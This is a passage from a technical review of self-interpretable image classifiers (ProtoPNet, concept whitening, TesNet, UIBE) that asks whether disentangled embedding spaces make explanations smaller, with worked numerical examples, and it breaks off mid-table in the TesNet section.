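# Transparent embedding spaces for image recognition, and whether disentangling makes explanations smaller

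## Image classifiers that give reasons, and what counts as a small explanation

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or car models. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual design into two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a set of numbers, and a classifier head turns those numbers into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

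When an image classifier answers "red-bellied woodpecker", a user may want to know what in the photograph led to that answer. Post-hoc methods are applied after training to find the reason, for instance by colouring the pixels that most affected the score. Networks that Wan and colleagues call self-interpretable are instead built so that a person can inspect the quantities that enter the class score.

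The designers of several networks of this second kind hope that a short list of concepts would explain a decision if each direction of the network's internal space, or each small region of the image, stood for a single concept recognisable to a person. Researchers call such a space disentangled. It is hard to tell whether disentangling shortens the list, because the same systems tend to change other things too. Their designers push most weights to zero, change the similarity measure, or end up with a more accurate classifier, and any of these alone might make explanations smaller.

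### From an image to a grid of vectors

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, a bird classifier. Its feature extractor turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells that keeps the rough layout of the picture. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. This vector is called a *patch*. It nominally corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, though the layers that compute it also use the surrounding pixels. These vectors lie in the *embedding space* (many papers write "latent space"), and each position in a vector corresponds to one coordinate, or axis, of that space.

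A single coordinate usually doesn't measure one nameable concept, such as redness or the curve of a beak. Ordinary training rewards only correct class scores, and the head can add and subtract coordinates freely, so a concept spread over a hundred coordinates works as well as a concept on one. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) acknowledge that earlier studies found some individual units that line up with a nameable concept. They object that such a unit need not hold all, or even most, of the network's information about the concept, and that the rest may be in many other units.

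Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, put numbers on the mixing. They used about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with seven recorded factors such as object colour, object shape and camera height. For each photograph they took the 512 numbers that a standard pretrained network (ResNet18) produced, and trained a small second network, a probe, to predict the seven factors from them. Two scores between 0 and 1 then describe how the probe used the coordinates:

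- *disentanglement* is 1 if every coordinate helps to predict only one factor;
- *completeness* is 1 if every factor depends on only one coordinate.

The probe recovered the factors almost perfectly, with an informativeness of 0.99 out of 1, but the information was thoroughly mixed across the coordinates, which scored 0.16 for disentanglement and 0.10 for completeness. The exact scores depend a good deal on the choice of probe. With a random forest, the same network scored 0.35 and 0.20, and raw pixels reached a disentanglement of 0.84.

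The network's own axes are also not necessarily the most meaningful ones. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a method for learning a new set of axes for an existing embedding space, and compares them with the original axes on four well-known networks. It shows images side by side for concepts that appear on both sets of axes, and this qualitative evidence favours the learned axes.

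### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

ProtoPNet works by resemblance rather than by single coordinates. It stores *prototypes*, vectors of the same length as a patch, with ten for each class. That makes 2,000 for CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species on which researchers test most systems of this family.

For a new photograph, the network compares every prototype with every patch. Nauta and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, describe the step as a window that slides over the grid and computes, at each location, the squared Euclidean distance between the prototype $p$ and the patch $z$ found there:

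$$d^2 = \sum_i (z_i - p_i)^2$$

A small distance should count as a strong match, so the network converts distance into similarity with a logarithm:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when patch and prototype coincide. A squared distance of 10 gives a similarity of about 0.1, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Similarity is nearly flat at large distances and rises steeply near zero, so only very close matches score high.

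Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per patch, and the network keeps the largest as the prototype's *activation*. A head prototype can therefore match a head anywhere in the image. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow activates a head prototype of its own species at 3.954 and a head prototype of the similar Brewer's sparrow at 1.447.

In the last step, the head computes a weighted sum of all 2,000 activations for each class, using that class's own weights. During the first stage of training, Chen and colleagues fix these weights at 1 for the class's own ten prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Later they train the weights too, with a penalty that pulls the negative ones towards zero, because they want few arguments of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one".

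At this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers learned in training. To give people something to look at, Chen and colleagues replace it with the nearest patch from any training image of the same class, so every prototype has a source photograph. They crop that photograph to the smallest rectangle around its most strongly activated region (the top 5 per cent of values), and this crop is the "that" in "this looks like that".

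The conference version of Chen and colleagues' paper shows how the model scores an image of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a prototype with an activation of 6.499, which is multiplied by a weight of 1.180 to give 7.669 points. The wing adds 4.950 points and another prototype adds 4.310. The total for red-bellied woodpecker is 32.736, against 16.886 for red-cockaded woodpecker. The three contributions printed in the figure add up to 16.929, slightly more than half of the winning score, and the rest comes from matches the figure leaves out.

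This design's explanations may repeat themselves, because nothing in training keeps the prototypes of a class distinct. Training pulls patches towards the prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from those of other classes, but no term pushes the ten prototypes of a single class apart. To show that the embedding space makes sense, Chen and colleagues display the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay, and all three are wings. For a cardinal, all three are heads. This is fair evidence for their claim that prototypes represent consistent parts of the bird, but it also means that three lines of explanation may give little more information than one.

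On cropped bird images, ProtoPNet's accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same network without prototypes. Chen and colleagues recover the loss by adding up the scores of three separately trained ProtoPNets, which together reach 84.8 per cent. The combined model reasons in the same way, but it has thirty prototypes per class to show instead of ten, so the higher accuracy comes with a longer explanation.

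### What "disentangled" can mean

Eastwood and colleagues observe that the field has no single accepted definition of disentanglement. The definitions all describe a space where different concepts lie along different directions that do not overlap. Beyond that, systems vary in what their training enforces.

Concept whitening, the method of Chen, Bei and Rudin, matches axes to labelled concepts. The designers choose the concepts beforehand and collect example images of each. A step called whitening removes the correlations between coordinates, and training then rotates the space until, for example, images of airplanes have high values on the airplane axis. The labelled examples are needed to choose the rotation, because a whitened space stays whitened however it is rotated.

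TesNet, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, gives each class its own set of concept vectors and requires the vectors within a class to be perpendicular to one another. They can point in any direction relative to the axes, and no one labels them. The vectors of all classes could not be mutually perpendicular in a 512-dimensional space like ProtoPNet's, because ten vectors for each of 200 species would require 2,000 perpendicular directions and the space can hold at most 512.

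PIP-Net assigns one dimension to each image part. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) sums up this design as "a prototype is a dimension". The value of coordinate 40 at a patch is the similarity between that patch and prototype 40, so there is no stored vector to measure distances from. PIP-Net also rescales the values at each patch to be positive and sum to one, so a patch that scores 0.9 on one part has only 0.1 left for all the others.

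*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) reports that TesNet's designers, Wang and colleagues, objected that ProtoPNet does nothing explicit to disentangle its prototypes. They designed TesNet to address this. In their supplementary material, they compare the angles between learned vectors and find that ProtoPNet's are correlated with one another, while TesNet's are close to perpendicular.

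Part of that contrast may come from how ProtoPNet scales its numbers. The final layer of its feature extractor puts every coordinate between 0 and 1, so no two vectors can point in opposite directions, and even two vectors with random, unrelated entries have a cosine of about 0.75 (the cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones). Chen, Bei and Rudin warn more generally that when all the data lie far to one side of the origin, every concept seems to point the same way. The wings of the Florida jay are therefore better evidence of duplication than the cosines are.

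### Why separate axes should shorten an explanation

A made-up example illustrates the argument for disentangling. If each axis of a 64-dimensional embedding space carries one concept, and a class's score depends only on red plumage, the head needs a weight of 1 on the red-plumage axis and zeros elsewhere, so the explanation has one line.

Now rotate the space. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. Dividing a 64-by-64 Hadamard matrix $H$ by 8, the square root of 64, gives every row a length of one, so multiplying by it turns the space without stretching it. If $x$ is a vector in the old coordinates and $y = Hx/8$ the same vector in the new ones, red plumage (the first old coordinate) becomes

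$$x_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \frac{H_{i1}}{8}\, y_i .$$

The same class score now takes 64 weights, each +1/8 or −1/8. The predictions are the same for every possible image, so the accuracy is too. But for an image with red plumage and no other concept, each of the 64 terms contributes 1/64 of the score, so showing the ten largest terms would account for 16 per cent of it.

Eastwood and colleagues test almost this case as an artificial benchmark, in which they mix each true factor evenly into all coordinates. In theory, such a space scores 0, the worst possible, on both disentanglement and completeness, although a simple linear probe recovers every factor without error. On the robot-arm photographs, the measured scores were 0.13 and 0.22, with perfect recovery. They also compared 30 learned representations on 14 further prediction tasks. Ease of use, meaning how simple a probe can be and still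 succeed, correlated strongly with performance (0.96 for linear probes), while disentanglement and completeness correlated with it much more weakly. Someone who cares only about accuracy therefore has little reason to disentangle a space, so the case for doing so has to rest on the benefit to people who read the explanations.

Whether the rotation lengthens an explanation depends on what the explanation lists. It lengthens explanations made of coordinates, such as PIP-Net's. ProtoPNet's explanations list resemblances between whole vectors, and rotating patches and prototypes together leaves every distance between them unchanged, so applying the Hadamard matrix to its embedding space would not make its explanations longer. The same holds for TesNet, which compares vectors by their dot product. For these two networks, the case for disentangling has to be about overlap between prototypes. Suppose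 two prototypes of length one have a cosine of 0.8. A patch identical to the first scores 1 on the first and 0.8 on the second, so the explanation lists one visible feature twice. If the prototypes are perpendicular, the patch scores 0 on the second. That seems a real gain, though a smaller and less certain one than going from 64 terms to 1, since two perpendicular vectors could still both pick out the wing.

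The argument also assumes that classes depend on few concepts. A class that depends on thirty concepts needs thirty terms even when each concept has its own axis. That is about half of the full 64, but still far too many to take in at a glance. Disentangling can even make an explanation longer. A class whose score adds and subtracts all 64 concepts in the pattern of one row of the Hadamard matrix needs 64 terms in the disentangled space but only one in the rotated space. Disentangling shortens explanations if bird species and car models differ by a handful of nameable features, which depends on the birds and cars as much as on the network.

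Sparsity is separate from disentangling. Forcing most of the head's weights to zero shortens an explanation whatever the axes mean, even if each axis is a mixture of concepts that no one can name. A head can also put a small weight on every axis when each one represents a single concept, which makes the explanation long. So if a system has both clean axes and short explanations, that alone doesn't show whether disentangling or sparsity made the explanations short.

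An explanation may also need to list concepts that are absent from the image, because a class wins only if no rival scores higher. Suppose class A depends on one concept with a weight of 5, and the image shows that concept at 0.9, for a score of 4.5. Class B depends on thirty other concepts, each with a weight of 1 and a maximum value of 1. All thirty are absent, so B scores 0, but someone told only about A's concept can't rule out a score of 30 for B. To be sure that A wins, they need to know that at least 26 of B's concepts are absent, which limits B to 4. Proving that A wins therefore takes 27 facts, although one is enough to explain A's score. Soria, Grastien and colleagues use this logic for PIP-Net. They start from the prototypes with a non-zero weight for the predicted class, assume that all the others take the values most favourable to its rivals, and add facts until no rival can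 win.

### Three measures of size, and why they disagree

Papers on these networks count at least three different things when they call an explanation small.

*Items shown* is the number of prototypes or concepts the user sees, which the designer chooses. According to Soria, Grastien and colleagues, ProtoPNet's standard display shows the most activated prototypes up to a preset limit, which in practice is ten, the number of prototypes in each class.

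*Active features* is the number of features that contribute to the class score. It depends on the weights, and sometimes on how small a weight must be to count as zero. Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's final weights for other classes' prototypes as approximately zero, which suggests about ten active features per class. Soria, Grastien and colleagues call the same kind of head dense because every prototype slightly influences every class, so by their description the count could approach 2,000.

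A *sufficient set* is a set of facts that together guarantee the prediction, so every image for which they hold gets the same class. The idea comes from formal logic, and Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) applied it to embedding spaces in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. They call a sufficient set whose facts concern prototypes and patches an *abductive latent explanation* (ALE). They look for *subset-minimal* sets, where removing any one fact destroys the guarantee. Such a set need not be the smallest possible, because a different selection of facts might be smaller.

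They introduce the idea with a toy network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins, and it is small enough to try all three measures on. The names in the table are there to help the reader, and the computation doesn't use them.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
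| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If the display shows only the best match, the royal beak, the number of items shown is 1. The number of active features is 3, because three prototypes have both a non-zero weight for royal and a non-zero activation.

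The royal beak alone does not guarantee a prediction of royal. Someone who sees it as the top match can infer that no other activation exceeds 8, but an image with activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 would also fit, and it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. Adding the second-best match, the emperor neck patch at 3, limits every unlisted prototype's activation to between 0 and 3. In the worst case for the prediction, the emperor beak and the black back are both at 3 and the yellow crests are at 0, which gives 81 for emperor and 95 for royal. Royal still scores higher, so the top two matches are enough to guarantee the prediction.

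That count depends on an unstated rule that any activation left off the list is no stronger than the weakest one on it. Without the rule, and if activations can take any value from zero upwards, guaranteeing the prediction takes four facts: the activations of both emperor prototypes, of the black back and of the royal beak. The size of a sufficient set therefore depends on which facts are allowed and what the reader may infer about unlisted activations. In a full ProtoPNet, a fact can also concern one prototype at one patch. With 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes, there are 98,000 such facts, so a count of patch-level facts is hard to compare with a count of prototypes.

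The same penguin therefore has an explanation of size 1, 3, 2 or 4. Entanglement doesn't cause this spread, because each of the five prototypes already stands for one thing with a plain name. The measures also respond to different changes. Editing the display can halve the number of items shown, and penalizing the weights reduces the number of active features, but the sufficient set depends on how high the rivals could score, and neither change necessarily affects that. The gap between what is displayed and what would guarantee the prediction is wide on trained networks, where Soria, Chihani and colleagues found that the ten most activated prototypes are rarely enough to guarantee ProtoPNet's prediction. They assume that people understand a smaller set more easily, which none of the three measures can test.

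## Concept whitening, which gives each labelled concept its own axis

Concept whitening is a single neural network layer that matches axes to labelled concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2020. The concepts can differ from the classes the network predicts. For example, a network that sorts photographs into airfields, bedrooms and libraries can have axes for airplanes, beds and books.

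The new layer replaces batch normalisation, which many image networks already contain. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each coordinate to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It handles the coordinates one at a time, so correlated coordinates stay correlated. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) adds that the result of such scaling depends on the starting coordinates. The vectors can therefore still form a long, thin cloud, in which two unrelated concepts may lie in nearly the same direction from the centre. Any method that reads concepts as directions will then treat them as similar.

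### Whitening the space and then turning it

Write the vectors of $n$ samples as the columns of a matrix $Z$, with mean $\mu$. Whitening computes

$$\psi(Z) = W(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^T), \qquad W^T W = \Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Afterwards every coordinate has a variance of one and no two coordinates are correlated.

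Take a made-up space with two coordinates, each of variance one, whose correlation is 0.8. Suppose the average airplane lies at (2, 1) and the average bed at (1, 2), measured from the centre. The cosine between them is 0.8, so they look like close relatives. One valid whitening matrix is

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.8}}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which moves the airplane to (2.24, 0) and the bed to (0, 2.24). Each concept now has an axis to itself.

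The concepts line up with the axes here only by luck. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) describes two standard methods for choosing $W$, ZCA whitening and PCA whitening. The matrix above uses ZCA. PCA sends the same airplane to (1.58, 1.58) and the same bed to (1.58, −1.58). The data are still white and the two concepts are still perpendicular, but each axis now mixes both concepts. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that infinitely many matrices meet the whitening condition. If $Q$ is any rotation, then $(Q^T W)^T (Q^T W) = W^T Q Q^T W = W^T W$, so $Q^T W$ whitens the data as well as $W$ does.

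Chen, Bei and Rudin use this freedom to place the concepts. For each concept $c_j$ they collect $n_j$ example images with vectors $Z_{c_j}$, and they look for the rotation $Q$, with columns $q_1, \dots, q_d$, that solves

$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j}\, q_j^T\, \psi(Z_{c_j})\,\mathbf{1} \qquad \text{subject to } Q^T Q = I.$$

The sum adds together the average value of each concept's examples on that concept's axis, for all $k$ concepts. The constraint keeps the axes orthonormal. Without it, stretching the axes could increase the sum without limit, and two similar concepts could end up on the same direction. The other $d-k$ axes have no assigned concept and span the remaining directions.

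Whitening treats each patch as a separate sample. To get one activation per image, the method takes the highest value in each small region of the grid, then averages these maxima.

Training alternates between the class labels and the concepts. The network first trains on its class labels with $Q$ fixed. After every 20 batches, a training step uses a batch of example images for each concept to turn $Q$ slightly, with everything else fixed, by a formula that keeps $Q$ exactly orthogonal. The concept images therefore never adjust the feature extractor directly. They turn each axis towards where the network already places images of its concept, such as airplanes, and training on the class labels then continues with the new axes. If the network is already trained, one more pass over the training data is usually enough.

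### Why someone has to supply the concepts

The freedom to rotate is a simple case of a more general obstacle. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data using only the data itself. If two or more independent factors $z$, such as the colour and position of an object, generate the images, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but $\partial f_i(u) / \partial u_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$, so changing any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$. The images alone don't determine whether $z$ or $f(z)$ generated them, and a space that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

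If the factors are Gaussian, $f$ can be a rotation, which is the ambiguity that whitening leaves unresolved. But the theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones, because $f$ can bend the space as well as rotate it.

The theorem does not rule out disentangling in practice, because, as Locatello and colleagues note, real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists three alternatives: explicit supervision, implicit supervision, and built-in assumptions about methods and data. Concept whitening uses explicit supervision. The theorem does not consider the class labels that an image classifier has, but these don't determine the axes when a linear head follows, since the head can undo any rotation. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*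 (2022) gives an assumption that would replace concept labels. If concepts are statistically independent, do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and combine linearly in the embedding space, independent component analysis recovers their directions. This guarantee does not cover correlated concepts.

Locatello and colleagues also tested unsupervised disentanglement in practice, training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, mostly pictures of simple shapes and objects. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They also did not find that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. The models were trained to reconstruct images, so these results apply only loosely to classifiers.

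### Accuracy, separation and purity

Chen, Bei and Rudin ran their main tests on Places365, a large dataset of scene photographs. They took their concepts from MS COCO, a dataset in which annotators have drawn boxes around 80 kinds of object, and used the cropped objects as examples. In each of five runs, they picked three concepts at random, replaced one batch normalisation layer of a pretrained network with a concept whitening layer, and trained the network for one more pass through the data.

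| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The differences are small in both directions, and the extra pass of training alone could account for the two gains. Going from three to nine concepts lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So the named axes barely reduce accuracy, at least up to nine of them.

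To test whether the concepts had moved apart, "Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition" measured the cosine similarity between representations of images of different concepts in a late layer of ResNet18. The average was about 0.74 in the ordinary network and 0.05 with concept whitening. It was also about 0.74 in a network trained with the concept labels but no whitening, which was penalized whenever its first few coordinates failed to classify the concepts. This is the paper's most useful comparison for separating the effect of the labels from that of whitening, because it indicates that labels alone don't make concepts perpendicular.

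The correlations between axes also almost vanish on test images at every layer tested, whereas batch normalisation leaves many strong correlations. Concept whitening removes correlations by design, so this result confirms that the removal carries over to new images but is little evidence about what the axes mean.

A purity score measures how well each axis matches its concept. The score is the probability that a random image of the concept has a higher value on the concept's axis than a random image of one of the other 79 concepts, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 16th layer, the airplane axis scored 0.993, the person axis 0.966 and the bed axis 0.906. Across 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than both the best single coordinate of an ordinary network and the directions that two earlier methods, TCAV and IBD, fit to a trained network.

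In the second layer, the same three axes scored only 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692. The scores are lower because the airplane axis responds to white or grey objects on a blue background and the bed axis to warm colours, as the images at the top of each axis show. At this layer, "airplane" would be a one-word explanation, but it would mean something like "pale thing against blue".

### What the importance scores show, and explanation size

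The paper's measure of what a concept contributes to a decision is *concept importance*. Chen, Bei and Rudin shuffle the values on one axis among the test images, so that each image gets some other image's value, and compare the network's error with the error before:

$$CI_j = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}^{(j)}}{e_{\text{orig}}}.$$

A score near 1 means that scrambling the axis barely affects the network's performance. The airplane axis scores well above 1 for "airfield" and about 1 for "bedroom", as it should. Because the score is an average over many images, it can show that the network relies on airplanes to recognise airfields, but not why it classified a particular photograph as an airfield.

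The paper uses none of the three measures of explanation size. It shows the ten images that rank highest on an axis, which illustrate the axis but don't explain any decision. It doesn't count the axes that feed a class score or look for a sufficient set, though researchers who study such sets have since suggested that the layer might shrink them. The paper doesn't claim to provide short explanations. It says the layer helps clarify what the network does but doesn't fully account for the network's computations.

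Their medical case study comes closest to counting how many axes an explanation needs. They trained ResNet18 to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones on 9,058 images from the ISIC archive, with two concepts, "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across". Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 71.65 per cent for the ordinary network and 72.26 per cent with concept whitening. They measured each axis's importance by scrambling the axes one at a time. The age axis had an importance of about 1, which means it didn't matter. The size axis ranked near the third quartile of all 512 axes, so roughly 128 axes were more important. A list of reasons in order of importance would therefore include more than a hundred axes, all but a few of them probably uninterpretable, before the first named one. This ranking is crude, since axes can stand in for each other,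 but nothing here suggests that the two labelled axes shortened the explanation.

The most important axis had no label. Judging by the images that activated it most strongly, it may have represented irregular lesion borders, which doctors treat as a warning sign of melanoma. The archive has no labels for irregular borders, so this guess remained untested. In Duke Today's *accurate neural network computer vision without black box* (2020), Rudin presented this as a success for the method because it had "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset".

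### Choosing the concepts, and concepts that overlap

The most common complaint about the method is that someone must choose the concepts first, and the lesion study illustrates this too. Age and size were on its list because the archive happened to record them. The complaint is partly answered by the fact that the examples can come from any dataset, so nobody has to relabel the training images. That works less well when the training images don't contain the concept. On Places365, the bench axis responded to slats and wood textures, and the umbrella axis to tents. Example images also contain things other than the concept. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) deals with this by estimating a mask of the region where the concept appears and learning the rotation from that region only.

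Overlap between concepts is a harder problem, because real concepts are often correlated and whitening forces the axes to be uncorrelated. Chen, Bei and Rudin acknowledge this problem, using the example of airplanes and sky. If the presence of airplanes and sky has a correlation of 0.8 across a set of images, two uncorrelated axes cannot both track their concepts exactly. The best compromise that treats both concepts equally gives each axis a correlation of 0.89 with its own concept and 0.45 with the other, so the axis labelled "airplane" partly measures sky.

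One proposed remedy is to decorrelate only between general topics and let several correlated axes share a topic. Others have built similar variants. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) arranges 21 concepts in a tree and adds a training term that preserves the relation between parent and child concepts. *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening* (2026), which uses brain-scan measurements, whitens matching regions of the left and right hemispheres only partially, at a strength of 0.3 where 1 is full whitening, because the correlation between the two sides may itself be a sign of disease. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) describes a general choice between requiring fully uncorrelated axes and rotating them towards known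 variables, or relaxing that requirement to get a closer match. Relaxing it gives up some of the separation that was supposed to prevent repetition in explanations.

### What else an axis can carry

A concept's axis may also hold information about other concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a small network with concept whitening to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They gave "is a 1" and "is a 2" an axis each and left "is a 3" without one. Most runs scored high on purity for only one of the two concepts, so they studied a run that scored above 0.9 on both and also passed the original paper's other checks, on correlations and cosines. They then trained a second network on the full grid of values from a single axis. It could identify any of the three digits from any axis, labelled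 or not, with over 95 per cent accuracy.

The gap has two causes. The purity score reduces an axis to one number per image, while the grid behind that number can hold far more information. Uncorrelated quantities can also still depend on each other, because correlation only measures linear relationships.

The 95 per cent needs some discounting, because with six digits in about equal numbers, a network that always answered "not a 2" would be right 83 per cent of the time. The head of this network also receives only one averaged number per axis, so the layout of the grid is of little use to it. In most of Chen, Bei and Rudin's experiments, though, further layers follow the whitening and receive the whole grid.

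The head's weights are more worrying, because they can mislead anyone who reads them as an explanation. The digits 1 and 2 matter equally for the task, yet the head gave the axis for 1 a weight of 0.874 and the axis for 2 a weight of 0.056. A reader would conclude that being a 1 counts over fifteen times as much as being a 2. Presumably the network got most of its evidence for 2 from other axes. If so, an explanation that lists only the named axes is short because it leaves out evidence.

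Mahinpei and colleagues trace the leak to the use of graded scores. In another test, on a different kind of concept model, they trained a network to score how much an image looks like a 4 and how much like a 5, then used only these two scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. True labels for the two concepts would have given 50 per cent accuracy, since none of the digits was a 4 or a 5. The scores gave 69 per cent, because how much a digit looks like a 4 gives some information about which digit it is. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels, and reports an earlier finding that it persisted even with explicitly decorrelated concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend penalising every form of statistical dependence between axes, but warn that one axis could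 still encode several independent concepts.

### Looking for the axes after training

Another group of methods leaves the network as it is and searches for a better set of axes afterwards. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* introduces one, UIBE, that needs no concept labels. UIBE is based on the observation that a small patch of an image usually shows only one or two things. A patch of a red car, for example, is "car" and "red", but not "plane", "sky" or "white". So UIBE looks for a rotation under which each patch strongly activates only a few axes. This is the kind of built-in assumption that Locatello's theorem shows is necessary. The method also needs a penalty on axes that rarely respond, because with sparsity alone the new axes scored worse than the network's own on one of the two measures of interpretability.

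Both measures use photographs in which annotators have outlined concepts such as objects, parts and colours, to calculate how well the area where an axis is active overlaps with an outlined concept. The first measure adds up the overlaps of all axes, and the second counts only the best axis for each concept. UIBE did better than IBD, which fits one direction to each labelled concept, on the first measure but worse on the second, because several of UIBE's axes often matched the same concept. UIBE therefore also has duplicate axes, even though its axes are perpendicular by construction.

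The same paper measured the angles between IBD's 660 concept directions in a 512-dimensional space to find out whether good concept directions are perpendicular anyway. The angles averaged 85.7 degrees in one network and 88.2 in another. This is weak evidence that they are, because random directions in that many dimensions average 90 degrees with a spread of only about 2.5. The closest pair in the first network was 45.5 degrees apart. UIBE cannot represent pairs like that, and the paper concedes that perpendicular axes don't suit positively correlated concepts such as "car" and "car door".

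*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) ties the search to the network's decisions by removing from each patch everything that the axes detect in it, and rewarding axes whose removal leaves the classifier as unsure as possible. On the measure that counts each concept once, this raised the score from 28.4 to 31.5 for ResNet18 and from 18.5 to 26.9 for ResNet50. For VGG16 it rose only from 11.7 to 12.1, barely above the 11.9 of the network's original axes. Added up over all categories, ResNet18's original axes and UIBE's each detect 201 different concepts above a fixed, fairly low threshold, and the new axes detect 221. Rotation seems to improve the match between axes and concepts much more than it increases the number of concepts detected.

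These papers evaluate axes by how well they overlap with outlined concepts, but don't count how many axes a class score needs after the rotation. Even if that number fell, it would be hard to attribute the drop to disentangling, because UIBE also selects its axes for sparsity.

Researchers have since applied whitening to models other than image classifiers. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) uses the original layer, including its rotation, in networks that classify crystals. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) whitens CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space, after training and without changing any of its matching scores. On a dataset of small everyday images, the whitened axes correspond to animals, vehicles, plants and food. These categories are far broader than the features that distinguish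 sparrow species, such as beaks and wing bars. The paper also derives a quantity from the model, the spectral gap, that indicates in advance which axes can be trusted. Where the gap is small, the axes remain partly mixed.

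## TesNet, which gives each class its own set of perpendicular concept vectors

Wang and colleagues, who presented TesNet at the ICCV conference in 2021, consider concept whitening severely limited because someone must choose the concepts first, and it may be unclear which concepts a task needs. TesNet learns its concepts from the class labels alone, as ProtoPNet does. It differs from ProtoPNet in how it compares patches with stored vectors, and it adds two training terms that push the stored vectors apart.

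Wang and colleagues want to keep the concept vectors apart because overlap makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed to the class score. They also object to ProtoPNet's Euclidean distance because it implicitly treats the patches around a prototype as a round, Gaussian cloud, which they think is too simple for real images.

### How TesNet scores a goldfinch

TesNet adds two small layers to a standard feature extractor. They reduce each patch to 64 numbers, or to 128 if the extractor is one of the VGG networks. Each class has ten concept vectors with the same number of coordinates, which makes 2,000 for CUB, and training keeps each of them at length one. The activation of concept vector $b_j$ is its largest dot product with any patch $p$ of the image:

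$$a_j = \max_p \; p^\top b_j = \max_p \; \|p\| \cos\theta_{p,j},$$

where $\theta_{p,j}$ is the angle between the two. Papers often call this cosine similarity, but a true cosine would leave out the patch's length $\|p\|$. As Soria and colleagues point out, a patch twice as long as another scores twice as high even if both point in exactly the same direction. They restrict themselves to patches of length one when they derive guarantees for TesNet.

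Wang and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a photograph of a European goldfinch. They show the three concepts that add most to the score for the correct class, and the three that add most to the score for a wrong class, the black-capped vireo.

| Class | Concept | Activation | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European goldfinch | black and yellow wing | 5.792 | 1.021 | 5.913 |
| | head | 5.726 | 0.956 | 5.474 |
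| | brown plumage | 5.716 | 0.934 | 5.338 |
| | *total, all concepts* | | | 38.137 |
| Black-capped vireo | first | 5.199 | 1.071 | 5.568 |
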